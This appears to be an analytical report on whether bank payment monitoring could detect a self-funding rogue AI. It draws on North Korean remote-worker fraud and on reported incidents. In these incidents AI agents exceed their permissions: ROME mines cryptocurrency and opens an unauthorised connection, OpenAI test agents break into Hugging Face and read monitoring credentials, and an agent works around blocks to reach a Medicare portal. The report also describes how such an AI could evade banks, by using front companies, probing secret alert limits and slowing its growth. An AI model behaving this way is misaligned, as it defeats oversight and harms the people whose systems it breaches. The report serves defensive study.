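| Honest customers | Honest accounts with signs of automation, among those without a registered agent | How many times more common in a rogue AI's account |
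|---|---|---|
| None use agents | 1% | 90 |
| 20% use agents, none register them | 18.8% | 4.8 |
| 20% use agents, half register them | 10.9% | 8.3 |
| 20% use agents, 95% register them | 2.1% | 43 |

Registering half the agents would help only a little, because an unregistered agent would not be suspicious in itself until nearly all honest users registered theirs.

### Objections to registration

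Uptake on that scale is unlikely if registration stays voluntary. Wang and colleagues note that four of the seven agents they tested do not use Web Bot Auth, and that the other three can choose when to sign. Anyone can also run an open-source agent that no company will register for them. Banks could require registration for access, but to detect unregistered agents they would again have to tell software from people.

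The law on agents' access is unsettled too. A 2024 federal rule would have required banks to share account data with third parties a customer had authorised, but a court stopped its enforcement. In August 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sent a revised proposal to the White House for review. According to National Law Review, one open question is who counts as a customer's authorised representative.

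Customers may also see little benefit in registering if they would still bear the losses from an agent's mistakes. Engadget argues that someone who gives an agent their password is unlikely to get their money back if it makes a mistake, because US law would treat the payment as the customer's own choice. A bank could offer registered users better protection at its own expense.

Stolen credentials are another weakness. An AI that obtained a registered agent's key could give instructions in that agent's name until someone noticed. The limits on the key would cap the loss, so the theft would do less damage than that of a password. But the bank's records would point to a principal who knew nothing about the instructions.

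A rogue AI with its own company would not need to steal a key, because the company's owner on paper could register the agent, set generous limits and accept responsibility for it. The bank would then have a real person's name and an innocent explanation for every sign of automation in the account. Like the identity check, registration could not show that this person was in charge. It would help only after something else had raised suspicion, by giving police someone to question and the bank a key to cancel.

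Registration would also reduce privacy, since it would create a record of who uses which agent and what they allow it to do. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a website that can identify an agent's model can choose attacks known to work on that model. A stolen register that listed each agent's model would let criminals do the same. Banks could leave out the model and record only the principal, the limits and the key, but then investigators couldn't use the register to find other copies of an escaped model.

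## What exposed North Korean remote workers and AI systems acting without permission

American prosecutors already know of people who lend their names to work they do not control. For years North Korea has placed programmers in remote jobs abroad under false or stolen identities, with help from people in the employers' countries. The programmers do real work for ordinary pay, and most of the money goes to their government. Fortune (2025) puts the cost to American and European companies at up to $600 million a year.

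North Korean remote workers resemble a self-supporting rogue AI more closely than a terrorist cell does, because they need to keep earning money and they use someone else's identity. Several AI systems have also acted without permission, although none is known to have tried to support itself financially. Both sets of cases provide evidence of what first raises suspicion, how long that takes and whether payments play a part.

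### How the North Korean scheme works

Companies usually mail a laptop to a new remote employee. A North Korean working from China needs an American address to receive it and an American internet connection to avoid suspicion. A helper in the United States provides both by running a "laptop farm", keeping the laptops switched on at home while the workers operate them from abroad.

The US State Department, Treasury and FBI described the scheme in joint guidance in May 2022. They estimated that some workers earned more than $300,000 a year each and that a team could earn more than $3 million. The guidance also listed warning signs, including:

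- logins to one account from several countries within a short time
- several freelancers' accounts that log in from the same internet address
- accounts that stay logged in for a day or more without a break
- the same document templates in bids from supposedly different people
- frequent transfers through payment platforms, especially to bank accounts in China.

Freelance websites and employers can notice the first four signs more easily than banks can. An AI that worked under several names could also show all four, unless it carefully separated its accounts. Only the last sign appears in payment records, and it depends on where the money goes. An AI would have no particular reason to send money to China, except perhaps to rent cheaper servers.

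### The Arizona laptop farm

Christina Chapman, of Litchfield Park, Arizona, ran one of the largest known laptop farms. She began helping North Korean workers in October 2020, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Christina Chapman*. AZPM, an Arizona public broadcaster, reports that the scheme used 68 stolen American identities. According to The Record's *Arizona woman sentenced to 8.5 years for running North Korean laptop farm*, 309 companies hired the workers, including a television network and a car maker. Chapman attached notes to the laptops to track which company and identity each belonged to.

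Marlow's *Arizona Woman Sentenced to Over Eight Years in Prison* (2025) reports that the authorities seized the laptop farm, which held more than 90 computers, in 2023. Prosecutors charged Chapman in May 2024. She pleaded guilty in February 2025 and received a sentence of 102 months that July. The scheme generated more than $17 million for her and North Korea, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025).

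That is about $55,000 per company, which would not look unusual on any employer's payroll. But over three years the total averages roughly $470,000 a month, enough to rent 27 eight-processor servers, which is probably more than a frontier model would need. An AI that could get and keep these jobs could have paid to run such a model throughout the scheme. It is doubtful that current systems could get and keep such jobs, since the best agent tested in July 2026 failed most of the freelance projects it attempted, and a salaried job also involves attending meetings and working with colleagues.

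Chapman charged the North Koreans $176,850, about 1% of the scheme's revenue, and the court ordered her to pay that amount. An AI that earned about as much as the scheme did could easily afford a helper.

The arrangement was also fragile, because a search of one house could expose more than 90 computers. Chapman's home address connected workers whose employers had no reason to share information with each other. Prosecutors also found links beyond the house. Paganini (2025) reports in *Arizona woman sentenced for aiding North Korea* that they charged her alongside a Ukrainian, Oleksandr Didenko. Didenko sold false freelance accounts, and according to the Justice Department, one of his customers had asked for a laptop to be sent from another laptop farm to Chapman's.

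### Whether payments exposed the workers

The public record does not appear to show what first led investigators to Chapman. A bank may have reported her, but an employer, a victim of identity theft or an intelligence source could equally have started the case.

The Justice Department said that companies paid some of the workers' wages into her bank accounts by direct deposit and that she transferred money to people overseas. A private individual's account rarely receives wages for several people with different names. However, American banks can generally credit a direct deposit by account number alone, without checking that the employee's name matches the account holder's, so a bank could have had strong evidence in its records without ever looking at it.

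A check comparing the two names might catch similar helpers quickly, but it would also flag some couples who share an account and some people who changed their names. So a bank would do better to look for several unrelated names. An AI that billed its clients through a company would pass, because the name on the invoice would match the name on the account.

The workers' stolen identities could also expose them. When an employer reports wages to the tax authorities under a stolen name, the real person may receive a tax demand for income they never earned. This can take a year or more, since employers send annual figures only after the year ends. An AI that invented an identity would leave no such victim, but the invented identity might fail checks that a stolen one passes.

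The money was also hard to recover. The court ordered Chapman to forfeit $284,555.92 intended for the North Koreans, less than 2% of the scheme's revenue. Most of the rest had presumably been transferred before the authorities intervened.

In one case where the first alarm is publicly known, it came from security software and had nothing to do with pay. In July 2024, KnowBe4, an American company that provides computer security training, revealed that it had hired a North Korean programmer. He had passed four video interviews and a background check under a stolen identity. When his company laptop arrived, someone began loading malicious software onto it. This set off an alert, and KnowBe4 staff cut the laptop off from the company's systems within about half an hour.

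That worker gave himself away by doing something his job did not require. If he had just written code and collected his salary, he might have lasted much longer, as many of Chapman's workers did. The same would probably be true of an AI that concentrated on earning money and did not attack its employers.

### Where the likeness to an AI fails

North Korea's involvement gives banks and police more to look for. US sanctions prohibit almost all payments to the country, and the Treasury publishes the names of North Korean bankers and front companies. A match with one of these names can connect a programmer's wages to a government already under suspicion, but no such list exists for rogue AIs.

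The destination of the money also matters to investigators. A senior FBI agent in Phoenix told reporters that the income helped fund North Korea's nuclear weapons programme, which made the fraud a national security matter. Intelligence services have watched that programme for decades. An AI's income, by contrast, might go only to a hosting company.

In other respects, a state sponsor makes the workers harder to stop. It can train them, house them in friendly countries and replace a helper who goes to prison. A rogue AI would have to find each helper itself. Prosecutors in the Chapman case argued that even North Korea could not succeed without help from willing Americans. Their point applies to jobs that involve a company laptop and payroll paperwork, but less to an AI that sells software online.

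The scheme also relies on human staff. They can speak to a manager on camera and explain their work, which an AI could do only with convincing live video and sound. But they need sleep and wages, and they may talk to police or defect. An AI could take on more jobs without recruiting more workers.

### ROME and the firewall

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes the closest documented case to an AI acquiring money for itself. The researchers were training ROME, an AI agent for programming and similar tasks, by letting it try tasks repeatedly and rewarding success. During training, ROME did two things that were not in its task instructions. It diverted some of the processors to mining cryptocurrency, which means earning coins by performing calculations for a blockchain. It also opened an unauthorised connection from a training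 server to an outside computer.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall first flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers early one morning. Staff assumed it was an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured system or an outside attacker. But the alerts returned at irregular intervals across several training runs. When staff compared the alert times with the agent's activity records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

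The firewall detected the activity but did not show its cause. A bank might similarly flag a rogue AI's account but mistake it for a fraudster's. The researchers could correct their first explanation because they had a detailed log of the agent's every action, which a bank would not have.

Payments played no known part in the discovery of the mining. The agent used processors the researchers already had, so it did not need to rent any, and newly mined coins can go to a wallet without passing through a bank. The researchers mention that the diversion raised their operating costs, but do not claim that anyone noticed it from a bill.

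The researchers describe ROME's behaviour as a side effect of training an agent to use tools, so it is not good evidence that ROME had a plan for the money. Their account does not give dates, the amount mined or the wallet that received the coins. Mining on AI processors also tends to earn far less than the processors cost to rent, so an AI could not expect to cover its costs this way unless someone else supplied the hardware.

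### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit software flaws, and they went looking for material that would help them pass. OpenAI later published a detailed chronology, which shows that its staff had received several warnings before the breach:

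- On 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to.
- On 27 June, a security tool detected agents probing OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to the test but advised that it need not stop.
- On 5 July, a second alert followed an outage. Staff found that someone had taken over an internal software service, took it offline and revoked the agents' access.

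OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. Staff recognised the intruder as an autonomous AI system but did not know which model it used or who was running it. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

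OpenAI still had not connected the breach with its own tests when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether its data was affected. A new security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to examine the agents again. The next day they found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored in someone else's online account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those keys after the attack, and its investigators had come across the same account. The companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

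This case shows how quickly investigators can make progress with a seed. For days, each company had only part of the explanation, but once they spoke, they matched a few identifiers in less than a day. A bank account number could also serve as a seed if an escaped AI had paid for something.

These agents had little reason to pay for anything. They ran on OpenAI's processors and used passwords and keys that other people had accidentally published online, so a bank would have had nothing to detect.

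The earlier warnings also matter to banks, because detecting the activity was not enough. On 27 June, staff knew that the agents were responsible but let the test continue. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, the independent research groups that analysed the incident, to cover only 7 to 13 July. The public therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's own account of how staff handled the earlier warnings. In that account, the company accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

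Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents were later able to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. There is no indication that they used the credentials to switch the tool off, but the possibility is an argument for some monitoring outside the developer's control. If an AI disabled its developer's monitoring but had to pay for servers, a bank could still see the payments.

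### The Medicare portal

Nobody noticed for weeks that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The website publishes statistics about the use of health care. The agent had been asked to research medical spending, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. This happened in the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, according to the chronology in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

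The agent had first tried and failed to get restricted data from another government body. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that defence minister Richard Marles said the portal held aggregate figures rather than individual medical or banking records. The government still treated the breach as serious, partly because the agent had worked around systems that repeatedly blocked it.

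OpenAI found the intrusion by reviewing billions of past training and test runs; Australian government systems did not detect it. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The company then waited at least 29 days to notify the Australian agency that runs Medicare, about as long as a US bank is normally allowed for filing a suspicious activity report.

OpenAI sent its warning on 10 September to an email address that receives security tips from the public. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived, and the government announced it on 24 September, 97 days after the agent entered the portal.

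As in the Hugging Face case, the agent was using its developer's computers and didn't need to buy anything. OpenAI found the intrusion late, and only because it had kept records of what its agents did. If a rogue AI had left OpenAI's computers and run on rented servers, OpenAI would have had no such records to search.

### First alarms compared

The first delay in the table is the time between the unauthorised activity and the alarm. The last column describes what happened next, because an alarm did not always lead to the right explanation or a prompt response.

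| Case | First alarm | Delay before the alarm | After the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman's laptop farm | Not public | Unknown, but the scheme ran for about three years | Search in 2023, charges in May 2024 |
| KnowBe4's new employee | Security software on his laptop | Minutes after the malicious activity began | Staff cut off the laptop within about half an hour |
| ROME | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Not published | Staff first suspected an ordinary security problem |
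| Agents in OpenAI's research network | An internal team's observation on 26 May | Up to 18 days after the first known attempt to get around restrictions | Further alerts in June and July, but tests continued |
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring | A few days at most | OpenAI made the connection nine days after the breach began |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI's review of past runs | Up to 54 days | At least 29 more days before OpenAI notified Australia |

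In all five cases where the first alarm is known, that alarm came from computer security or a review of the agents' actions, not from payments. This is only weak evidence against financial monitoring, because four of the cases involved AI systems that had no bills to pay, and in the fifth, KnowBe4 caught its employee almost as soon as he started.

The AI systems were also inside their developers' infrastructure or had just reached beyond it. Developers can put alarms on their own networks, keep logs and stop a test. Once a rogue AI had moved to rented servers, its developer would lose most of these advantages, while banks and hosting firms might begin to see its payments. The short delays in the table are therefore weak evidence of how quickly anyone would find an AI that had left its developer's infrastructure entirely.

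Undiscovered cases are missing from the data, which probably makes detection look faster than it is. If an agent got into a website last month and nobody has noticed, the time it takes to discover the intrusion can't be counted yet. The Medicare breach would also be missing if OpenAI had not searched its old records. North Korean workers who do their jobs well and avoid malicious software are probably the least likely to appear in a prosecution.

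Companies also decide which incidents to publish. Anthropic and Meta disclosed breaches by their own models only in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it to exchange tips on cheating in tests. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose in its statement when it had learned of the incident. OpenAI argued that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing such behaviour.

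### A duty to report AI incidents

Australia plans to require AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents immediately, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. A new regulator could penalise companies that did not. The government has accepted all the recommendations of a review it ordered after the Medicare breach, and it intends to include these duties in legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting of breaches by their agents.

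For incidents like the Medicare breach, such a law could remove the month between OpenAI's internal record and its email. It would not shorten the 54 days before that, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. The law might discourage companies from searching old records as thoroughly as OpenAI did if each discovery risked penalties. The regulator could reduce that risk by treating companies leniently when they find and report old incidents themselves.

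Banks would still need a lead to start from, and the Hugging Face and Medicare cases probably offered none. The reports would also need to reach someone who could act on them immediately. OpenAI's email to Australia went unread for a day and a half in an inbox that staff checked once a day.

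## False alarms and what the signals are worth together

Without a lead from a developer or a victim, a bank would have to recognise a rogue AI's account by its behaviour. Large hosting bills, fast growth and automated logins also occur in legitimate accounts, so any rule based on them would raise false alarms. The proportion of false alerts would depend on the rule and on the base rate, which is the share of accounts that belong to the actor the bank is looking for. If the base rate is very low, most alerts will be false even when the rule is accurate.

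### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest when written in odds:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a signal appears in the accounts the bank is looking for than in innocent ones. A signal that is equally common in both has a ratio of 1 and doesn't help the bank tell them apart.

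Suppose a country has 100 million bank accounts, and 100 of them belong to a rogue AI. A rule flags 90% of the AI's accounts and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the share of innocent accounts it flags. These numbers are illustrative, and the 90% is generous, because nobody has tested a rule on a rogue AI.

1. Before any alert, the odds that a given account belongs to the AI are about 1 to 1,000,000.
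2. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 0.1%, or 900.
3. After an alert, the odds are 900 to 1,000,000, or about 1 to 1,100.

The rule therefore produces 90 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones. The table repeats the calculation for a terrorist cell with 10 accounts and a larger AI with 5,000. The last column assumes reviewers take the alerts in random order.

| Accounts sought | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right | Average number of alerts to reach a true one |
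|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell with 10 | 9 | 100,000 | 0.009% | 10,000 |
| AI with 100 | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% | 1,100 |
| AI with 5,000 | 4,500 | 100,000 | 4.3% | 23 |

An AI with many accounts would be much easier to find than a terrorist cell, provided the rule flagged its accounts more often than innocent ones. With a 0.1% chance of flagging each account, the earlier estimate was that an AI with 5,000 accounts would almost certainly have at least one flagged. But if the rule also flags 0.1% of innocent accounts, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a flag is no evidence that an account belongs to the AI.

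A higher base rate does not necessarily solve the problem. *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, by the digital-rights group epicenter.works, gives the example of a test that is 99% accurate, used on a million people of whom 100 are terrorists. The test flags 99 terrorists and 9,999 innocent people, so only about 1% of its alerts are right.

### Published alert figures

Real monitoring systems also produce many alerts that lead to no further action. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed American banks, which reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. The institute represents banks, which have an interest in showing that the present rules are wasteful.

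Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, divides 5,957 related FBI arrests by all the reports that US financial institutions filed in the 2025 fiscal year, and gets a success rate of 0.02%. But only about 4.8 million of those reports concerned suspicious activity. Most of the rest were routine reports of large cash transactions, which are not accusations and so should not count as false alarms.

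BIS cites reports that as many as 95% of the alerts from banks' systems are wrong. Publications often call this share the false positive rate, but it differs from the false alarm rate, which is the share of innocent accounts that are flagged. In the example of the AI with 100 accounts, 99.9% of alerts are wrong even though the rule flags only 0.1% of innocent accounts.

*Project Hertha* shows how much the base rate matters. About 1% of its simulated accounts were illicit, which is 10,000 times the base rate in the example. When the payment system's software flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 95% of the flags were right. If the test accounts had the same 1% base rate, a flag raised the odds that an account was illicit from 1:99 to 19:1, a likelihood ratio of about 1,900. With a base rate of one in a million, the same likelihood ratio would make only about 0.2% of alerts right.

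High accuracy is possible when the target is common and well documented. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes software for finding mule accounts. In live use, it raised the share of correct alerts from 61% to 89%. Analysts also saw a use for alerts on accounts that had not yet moved much money, because they could watch these accounts for a few weeks and harmful activity often appeared in that time. Waiting might reveal less about a rogue AI, which could keep using its account just to pay its hosting bill.

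### What reviewers could do with 100,000 alerts

The security writer Schneier argues in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror* that terrorist plots are so rare, and so lacking in a clear profile, that false alarms would make even a very accurate system useless. The number of alerts alone does not quite support this. A hundred thousand alerts is less than 1% of what the surveyed banks reviewed in 2017. Axelsen and colleagues cite benchmarks of about two hours for an average suspicious activity report and up to 21 for a complex one. At two hours each, the alerts would occupy about 100 full-time reviewers for a year, while the surveyed banks employed over 14,000 people on financial-crime compliance.

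Reviewers might also fail to recognise a true alert when they reached it, which is the greater difficulty. Schneier contrasts terrorism with card fraud, where a phone call to the cardholder settles a false alarm in minutes. The cardholder knows whether the purchase was genuine and has good reason to tell the truth. If a bank phoned the owner of an AI's front company, the owner would probably confirm the payment.

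Good review could still make a poor rule useful. If reviewers dismissed 99.9% of the false alerts and kept 90% of the true ones, the 90 true and 100,000 false alerts would fall to 81 true and 100 false. But the reviewers would need evidence that the rule had not used, such as whether the company's supposed staff exist.

### Judging accounts in groups

Improving the rule for single accounts would still leave almost all alerts false. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of compliance software, cites a study in which AI models produced 30% fewer false positives than traditional rules, and a test at the Norwegian bank DNB that cut manual reviews by 51%. In the example, halving the false alerts would raise the share of alerts that are correct from 0.09% to 0.18%, and a false alarm rate ten times lower would raise it to 0.9%.

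Suppose that software sorts the 100 million accounts into groups of 100 that share a device or address, and that the AI's 100 accounts form one group. The bank keeps the original rule but investigates a group only if the rule flags at least five of its members. The rule would flag about 90 accounts in the AI's group. In an innocent group it would flag 0.1 accounts on average, and the chance of it flagging five or more would be about 7 in 100 million if the flags were independent. Among a million groups, the bank would expect 0.07 false alarms, so it would find the AI's group and probably no other.

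This calculation is too favourable, because honest members of a group, such as online shops with the same accountant and hosting firm, may all trigger the same rule. If this happened in one innocent group in 10,000, the bank would have 100 false alarms and one true one. About 1% of alerts would be right, which is still 11 times better than before. Reviewers could also examine all 101 groups closely.

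Simulations also show gains from looking at payments across banks, though smaller ones. In the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora*, machine learning within single banks produced about 40% fewer false positives than rules, while a national view of payments produced about 75% fewer. Rules within single banks found at most 25% of the money launderers. Machine learning more than doubled that share, and the best model found about 80% with data from several countries.

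However, a network view does not guarantee accurate alerts. On synthetic data, about 70% of alerts from the best methods in *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) were correct for most laundering patterns, but fewer than half of the alerts from two earlier network methods were correct.

Grouping also helps less when there is little to group. BIS found that payment-system data was considerably less effective against schemes that used few accounts and a mix of payment methods, such as cash and transfers. Many terrorist cells move money this way.

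If an AI had only one account, a bank could still judge its payments together. However, *TRACK* (2026) found that averaging over all of an account's transactions could hide a few suspicious ones among many ordinary ones. Methods that picked out the most informative transactions avoided this problem, and they still produced few false alarms as the researchers added ordinary activity.

### When signals can be multiplied

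A bank might also combine several weak signals from one account. If three signals each had a likelihood ratio of 20, multiplying them would give 8,000. This is correct only if the signals are independent within each class of account, so that an innocent account with one signal is no more likely than other innocent accounts to show the next, and the same holds for rogue accounts. Otherwise, the calculation has to allow for what the bank already knows:

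ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B among accounts that already show A

Large spending, many accounts and fast growth tend to occur together because all three come with size. Suppose large spending has a ratio of 20. Among accounts that show it, 80% of the AI's and 50% of the honest ones belong to customers with many accounts, so that signal adds a factor of only 1.6. Among accounts with both signals, 90% of the AI's and 60% of the honest ones show fast growth, which adds a factor of 1.5. (These percentages are illustrative too.)

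| Signal | Ratio on its own | Ratio after the signals above it |
|---|---|---|
| Large spending | 20 | 20 |
| Many accounts | 20 | 1.6 |
| Fast growth | 20 | 1.5 |
| All three | 8,000 | 48 |

With a base rate of one in a million, a bank that multiplied the ratios would count nearly the same evidence three times and put the odds at 1 to 125. The correct odds are about 1 to 21,000.

Two warning signs often appeared together in one set of synthetic data. Huda, Foo and colleagues (2025), in *AMLNet*, simulated 1,745 laundering transactions and compared them with patterns recognised by Australia's financial intelligence unit. Unusual volumes appeared in 84.9% of the transactions and layering (passing money through a chain of accounts) in 78.5%, so at least 63% showed both. To know how much the second sign adds, a bank would also need to know how often the two occur together in innocent accounts.

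In the BIS study, banks and the payment system each gave accounts a risk score, based partly on the same payments. Simply merging the two scores worked less well than training the banks' software to recognize where the payment system's score was useful.

Evidence from an unrelated source helps much more. Suppose a developer learns that its escaped model was one of only 50 customers who rented a server from a certain hosting firm on a certain afternoon. The odds that any one of those customers is the model are then 1 to 49, instead of 1 to a million. A single signal with a ratio of 20 would raise the probability for that customer to 29%.

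### Learning without examples

A bank can already estimate a new rule's false alarm rate by running it on its own customers and counting the alerts, because nearly all its accounts have no link to a rogue AI. But it cannot measure how often the rule would catch a rogue AI, because there is no confirmed case. Terrorist cells provide only a few examples, and even Oftedal's 40 cells used various methods.

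BIS tested how software performs without past cases to learn from. Software that only looked for unusual accounts found 6% of the illicit ones, and 92% to 95% of its alerts were wrong. Software trained on labelled examples found 39%. The trained software also did better with unfamiliar crimes, finding 31% of the accounts in three kinds of laundering scheme after learning from seven other kinds. Training on known crimes might therefore help somewhat against a rogue AI. But the unfamiliar schemes were still money laundering, and the data contained no business accounts, which would be an AI's most plausible cover.

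Synthetic data, which a program generates, can make up for some missing examples. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) simulates people, companies and banks, and some of the people launder money from crimes such as smuggling and extortion. The simulation tracks illicit money from its source, so every laundering transaction has the correct label. Real data lacks such labels because most laundering goes undetected. Researchers can also change the amount of crime in the simulation, or compare one bank's data with the data from all banks.

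Software trained on synthetic records tends to perform worse on real ones. Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023), in *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*, modelled synthetic data on 20,000 real alerts from the Danish bank Spar Nord. They then trained software to predict which alerts the bank's staff had reported to the authorities, and measured how often it ranked a reported alert above a dismissed one. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. On real alerts, the best model trained on synthetic data scored about 64%, compared with 76% for the best model trained on real data. The synthetic data also failed to reproduce some ordinary customer habits, such as withdrawing round sums.

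Other artificial records leave out details that would matter in the search for a rogue AI. *Hybrid Data can Enhance the Utility of Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that a data set from JP Morgan omits account holders' type of business. Without this, software cannot check whether a large hosting bill is normal for the customer.

The more basic problem is that researchers would have to invent the rogue AI. They could program one to rent servers, sell software and pay helpers, then train a detector to find it. If the detector worked, that would show it could find an AI that behaved as they imagined, but a real one might behave differently.

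A red-team exercise, in which testers play the adversary, would avoid some of this guesswork. With a bank's permission, testers could let an AI agent run a real company under supervision without telling the bank's monitoring staff. The payments, suppliers and reviewers would be real, so the exercise could measure how long an alert took to appear and whether a reviewer dismissed it. No such public exercise appears to exist.

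Even a series of such tests would have limits. If a bank caught nine out of ten test agents, the true detection rate could be from about 55% to almost 100% (at 95% confidence). The testers would also have chosen the agents' goals and forbidden them to break the law, so the results might not apply to an AI willing to steal or bribe. No such test could measure the base rate, either.

### Adaptation and its price

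Detection rates can fall once the people or systems being monitored change their behaviour. *Project Aurora* assumed that laundering patterns stay the same over time, but European terrorist cells moved towards self-financing as controls on international transfers became stricter. In *Project Hertha*, banks working alone found 52% of the accounts in familiar schemes but only 33% in new ones, which gives a rough idea of what a criminal might gain by changing methods.

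An AI could experiment to learn which behaviour attracts attention. Suppose a bank questioned every payment above a secret limit somewhere between $1,000 and $100,000. An AI could find the limit to within $1,000 in seven trial payments by halving the range each time. Copies of the AI could then share the answer, whereas members of a terrorist cell rarely get a second attempt after an arrest.

Real banks would be harder to study. Customers never hear about most alerts or reports, so an AI whose payment went through could not tell whether the bank had noticed nothing or had already reported the payment. Each trial that provoked a question would leave a record, and the AI might lose the account. Banks could make these experiments less useful by changing their limits or selecting some payments at random for review.

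To avoid notice, an AI would also have to stay smaller or grow more slowly. If it avoided both large payments and a large group of accounts, it would have to spend less in total, because its total spending is the number of its accounts multiplied by the average spending in each. An AI that doubled every month would go from one server to 100 in less than seven months, while one that limited its growth to 5% a month to resemble an ordinary company would need almost eight years.

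Rules that never catch a rogue AI could therefore still limit what it does. They would give its developer and others more time to find it, and keep it smaller in the meantime. This works only if the AI knows or suspects that the rules exist and wants to grow. An agent that spends $600 a month and has no plans to expand could avoid notice while giving up almost nothing. So could an AI that needed only enough money for one harmful act.
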